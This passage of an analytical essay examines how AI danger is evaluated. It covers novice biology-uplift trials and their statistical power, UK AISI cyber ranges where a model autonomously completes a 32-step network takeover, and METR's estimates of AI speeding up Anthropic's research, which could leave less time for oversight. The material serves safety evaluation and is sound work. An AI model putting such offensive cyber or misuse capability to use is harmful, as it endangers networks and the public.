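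So perhaps half of the apparent failure at the bench was failure at a step where the models should have helped but often gave wrong advice. This weakens the case for treating inexperience as a lasting defence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

### What a null result can rule out

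The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's confidence interval is more useful than its conclusion. The upper end is 2.62 times the control group's completion rate of 6.6%, or about 17%. The trial is therefore evidence that AI did not raise completion much above one novice in six, but it is compatible with a rise from one in fifteen to one in six, which many people would find worrying.

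Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers handle null results with equivalence tests, in which they name in advance the smallest effect that would matter and claim safety only if the data exclude effects of that size. Their example is a fivefold improvement. Hong and colleagues' interval excludes that, but a fivefold improvement would mean a third of novices completing the core tasks. The same data would fail the test if the limit were twofold. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the limit, and choosing it requires a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be derived from trial data.

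The result is also limited to models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they had identified and cope better with badly written questions, so the researchers think future trials could find more uplift. The trial is therefore poor evidence about any model a company might release now.

The control group's result should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and METR regards settling part of that question as one of the trial's main benefits. If a later trial finds that AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, readers will have some idea of the rate without AI. That rate is still a rough estimate. Five of the 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and the next group of novices may differ from this one.

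### Cost, delay and the argument for testing people with AI

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. METR points out that a good written test costs a comparable amount to build, and puts the cost at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology test. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

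I would add, however, that a more conclusive trial would cost a good deal more.

By the usual sample-size formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 850 people, more than five times as many.

Delay is the harder problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the kind of small trial a developer can fit in before a release. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The comparison group had a rival model, Kimi K3, so the trial could measure only how much Beam helps beyond an AI that people already have.

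Small trials can still affect decisions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift results contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to become routine, with three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Uplift is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people alone. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the Virology Capabilities Test give an uplift of 27.7/5.1, or about 5.4. This ratio becomes unstable when people alone score close to zero, so reports should also give both scores. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

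To keep up with new model releases, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests and running human trials only to check predictions or when a prediction looks alarming. This approach would need data from many past trials, and in the main laboratory trial, high test scores misled the forecasters.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose reserving real participants for models close to deployment, with cheap tests of the model alone for screening and simulated users for quick iteration. They concede that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety. Such factors could make a novice fail in a laboratory, so simulation looks least suitable for the highest-stakes evaluations.

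METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models at once, and using written tests in between. A company could tighten safeguards if a trial turned out badly. METR accepts that this approach fails for releases that nobody can take back, or where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

Twice-yearly trials of novices would also miss people who already have training. Some critics think uplift to experts matters more, since experts are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2024 experts gained more than its students, but only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the comparison is unfair. METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials with expert teams now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

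## Judging danger without measuring people

The evidence an absolute test gives about a model doesn't depend on how well people would have done. If a model takes over a practice network without help, it can take over networks like that one, whether a skilled person would have needed an hour or a month.

### What a completed attack shows

UK AISI's cyber ranges are tests of this kind. A cyber range is a simulated company network whose weaknesses an attacker has to exploit in sequence. UK AISI places the model on the network with an objective and leaves it to work alone. In "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole corporate network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

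Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

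Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The exact rate may not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three attempts, that chance is 94% when p is 0.6 and 66% when p is 0.3.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is true on the ranges, where nobody defends the networks and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert staff who then lock the attacker out. The model also starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test whether it could break in. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and says it cannot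 be sure how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended ones.

Failure on a range is harder to interpret. The early version of Mythos Preview never finished "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems. It might also have done better with more tokens, since results were still improving at UK AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

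Estimates of human performance help evaluators interpret these tests, but they don't set the pass mark. UK AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours. If a competent intruder needed only ten minutes, the model's success would mostly mean cheaper attacks. At 20 hours, it suggests that someone without the skill or patience to do the work could now have the model do it. UK AISI also grades its shorter hacking exercises by human skill, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert ones. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and it will then have to decide how good a typical company's defenders are.

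### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not make it generally available. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies were to use the model to secure important software.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that model on a range of cyber tests and had been released without catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of the dispute to the tests. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were close to saturation.

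Epoch AI distinguished between two abilities that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is an attack that uses a known flaw. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

This comparison among AI models is enough to establish a jump, but not how dangerous the model is. If the trend had continued, an average leading model would have reached the same level around November 2026 and looked unremarkable, even though it could have written the same exploits.

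Epoch AI had no unsaturated test for finding flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. In May 2026 the count was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the companies had instead spent 3.6 times as much on searching with older tools, and discoveries had risen in proportion, the count would have been the same.

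Other evidence is mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it beat earlier tools. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as were earlier models, and that its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

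Researchers could separate Mythos Preview's contribution from the effect of extra spending without a human baseline. They could run it and an older model over the same code on the same budget and count the confirmed flaws each finds. But that experiment would not show how many of those flaws were new to attackers, and the case for giving defenders a head start depends on there being many. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know what attackers could already find with their own skills and existing tools.

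Past failures to find a bug can serve as a rough human baseline without any new testing of people. Mythos Preview found bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, which means that many people and tools had searched that code and missed them. However, nobody recorded how hard they had looked.

### Expert judgement of research speed

A model's ability to capture a network does not show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Developers track this speedup because a model that helps build its successor could leave less time for oversight. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. Anthropic had lowered its confidence in that estimate because its most concrete tests were saturating.

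METR tried to answer the question by sending staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, to study Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

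Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The news agency AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

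METR's figure is easy to confuse with Anthropic's, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI's growing help would explain 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would otherwise be 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the rate by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Any help AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise that figure. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's evidence and still disagree about whether AI has doubled the speed of research.

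The case for this kind of judgement is that experts can consider context that no test captures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what two researchers told METR. One said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The other thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. A benchmark would not reveal either of these things, and the second is a rival explanation that METR had to weigh. METR could also rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, because it had seen the figures.

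However, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

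Experts also disagreed. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Another group given the same access might well have reached a different estimate. METR could test this by giving two teams the same evidence and publishing their separate estimates, even if the evidence stayed secret.

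METR used expert graders differently in its November capability update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also performed worse than humans on a task that required scoring philosophical arguments.

The graders in the design task are well qualified because they build evaluations for a living. But whether a design is "useful" is a human judgment that only they can make, and a score of zero would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human designs the same graders approve without knowing who wrote them. If METR's staff reject nine out of ten of their colleagues' first drafts, a few rejected AI designs are weak evidence that AI designs are worse than human ones.

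### Asking staff how much AI helps them

Anthropic has also surveyed its own employees. A forum post by wunan quotes a METR researcher on the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported the model's test results. All the tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The gap between the two suggests that a few people gave very large answers.

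Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a staff survey as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research.

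Small samples are a serious problem, especially for reassuring answers. If none of 16 respondents thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, the share of all staff who think so could be as high as about 17%. A single missing answer matters in a group that small. Surveying more people would reduce this uncertainty, but not a bias that the whole staff shares.

There is some reason to suspect such a bias. Earlier METR research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers and got different answers depending on whether it asked about the speed or the value of their work.

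| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users at Anthropic, November 2025 | own uplift from AI | 2× (median) |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, 2026 | speed of their work | 3× (median) |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, 2026 | value of their work | 1.4× to 2× (median) |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | own speed with the best internal model | about 12× (average) |
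| METR's assessment team, October 2026 | Anthropic's rate of model improvement | about 2× |

The 12× figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It can be consistent with METR's own 2× figure, because an engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

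Anthropic also reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and proposes a stricter definition. Under that definition, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would have no preference between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

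Records of output avoid self-report, but interpreting them requires other assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

All these speedups are uplift figures that compare staff using AI with an imagined control group of the same staff doing the same work without it. A company could create a real control group by withholding the model from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks, though it would get less work done.

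### Whose abilities the thresholds mention

Several company thresholds have people written into them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, set these levels for "high" capability:

| Area | What the model can do | Human reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | meaningfully help a "novice" create a known threat | people with basic technical training, using tools from 2021 |
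| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit important flaws | none stated |
| AI self-improvement | help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |

An evaluator can't apply the biology threshold without some idea of what novices can do unaided. The cybersecurity threshold is better suited to an absolute test, although UK AISI's undefended ranges would not meet its requirement for hardened targets. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, "dramatic acceleration", can only be judged against an earlier or slower rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

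The 2021 date in the biology threshold excludes modern chatbots from the comparison. A developer could instead compare its model with everything people can use today, including rival models, as Reflection did when it gave its comparison group Kimi K3. A good argument for this is that withholding a new model protects nobody if a free one already helps novices just as much.

But it has the same problem that McCaslin and colleagues saw in comparing models only with each other. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and each new model raises the success rate by a quarter over the best model before it. The rate goes from 5% to 6.3%, 7.8%, 9.8% and 12.2%. A company that acts only if its model doubles the previous best rate would never act, even though the fourth model has more than doubled the success rate of novices without AI.

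Developers can avoid this by reporting comparisons both with no AI and with rival models. The first measures the total danger, and the second measures how much a single release adds to it. The choice of rivals also matters, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are free to download, but the owner of a closed model can still restrict it. A closed model's existence is therefore a weaker excuse for releasing another model. The comparison with no AI is becoming harder to make, because people now use AI routinely and would have to give it up for the study.

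Unlike these thresholds, a risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable harm, such as one successful attack per century. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 untrained people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that one in 10,000 succeeds without AI, an average of one success every 200 years. If a model raises the chance to one in 1,000 and all 50 can use it, the average becomes one every 20 years, well over the limit. If safeguards prevent all but five of them from using it, the average is about one every 105 years, which is just within the limit even though the model is as capable as before.

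A human baseline can help estimate the one-in-10,000 rate, though no trial could measure a rate that low directly. The number of people who would try and the number of deaths per attack have to come from intelligence work or guesswork. Capability thresholds are popular partly because they don't require those guesses.

The two kinds of threshold can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
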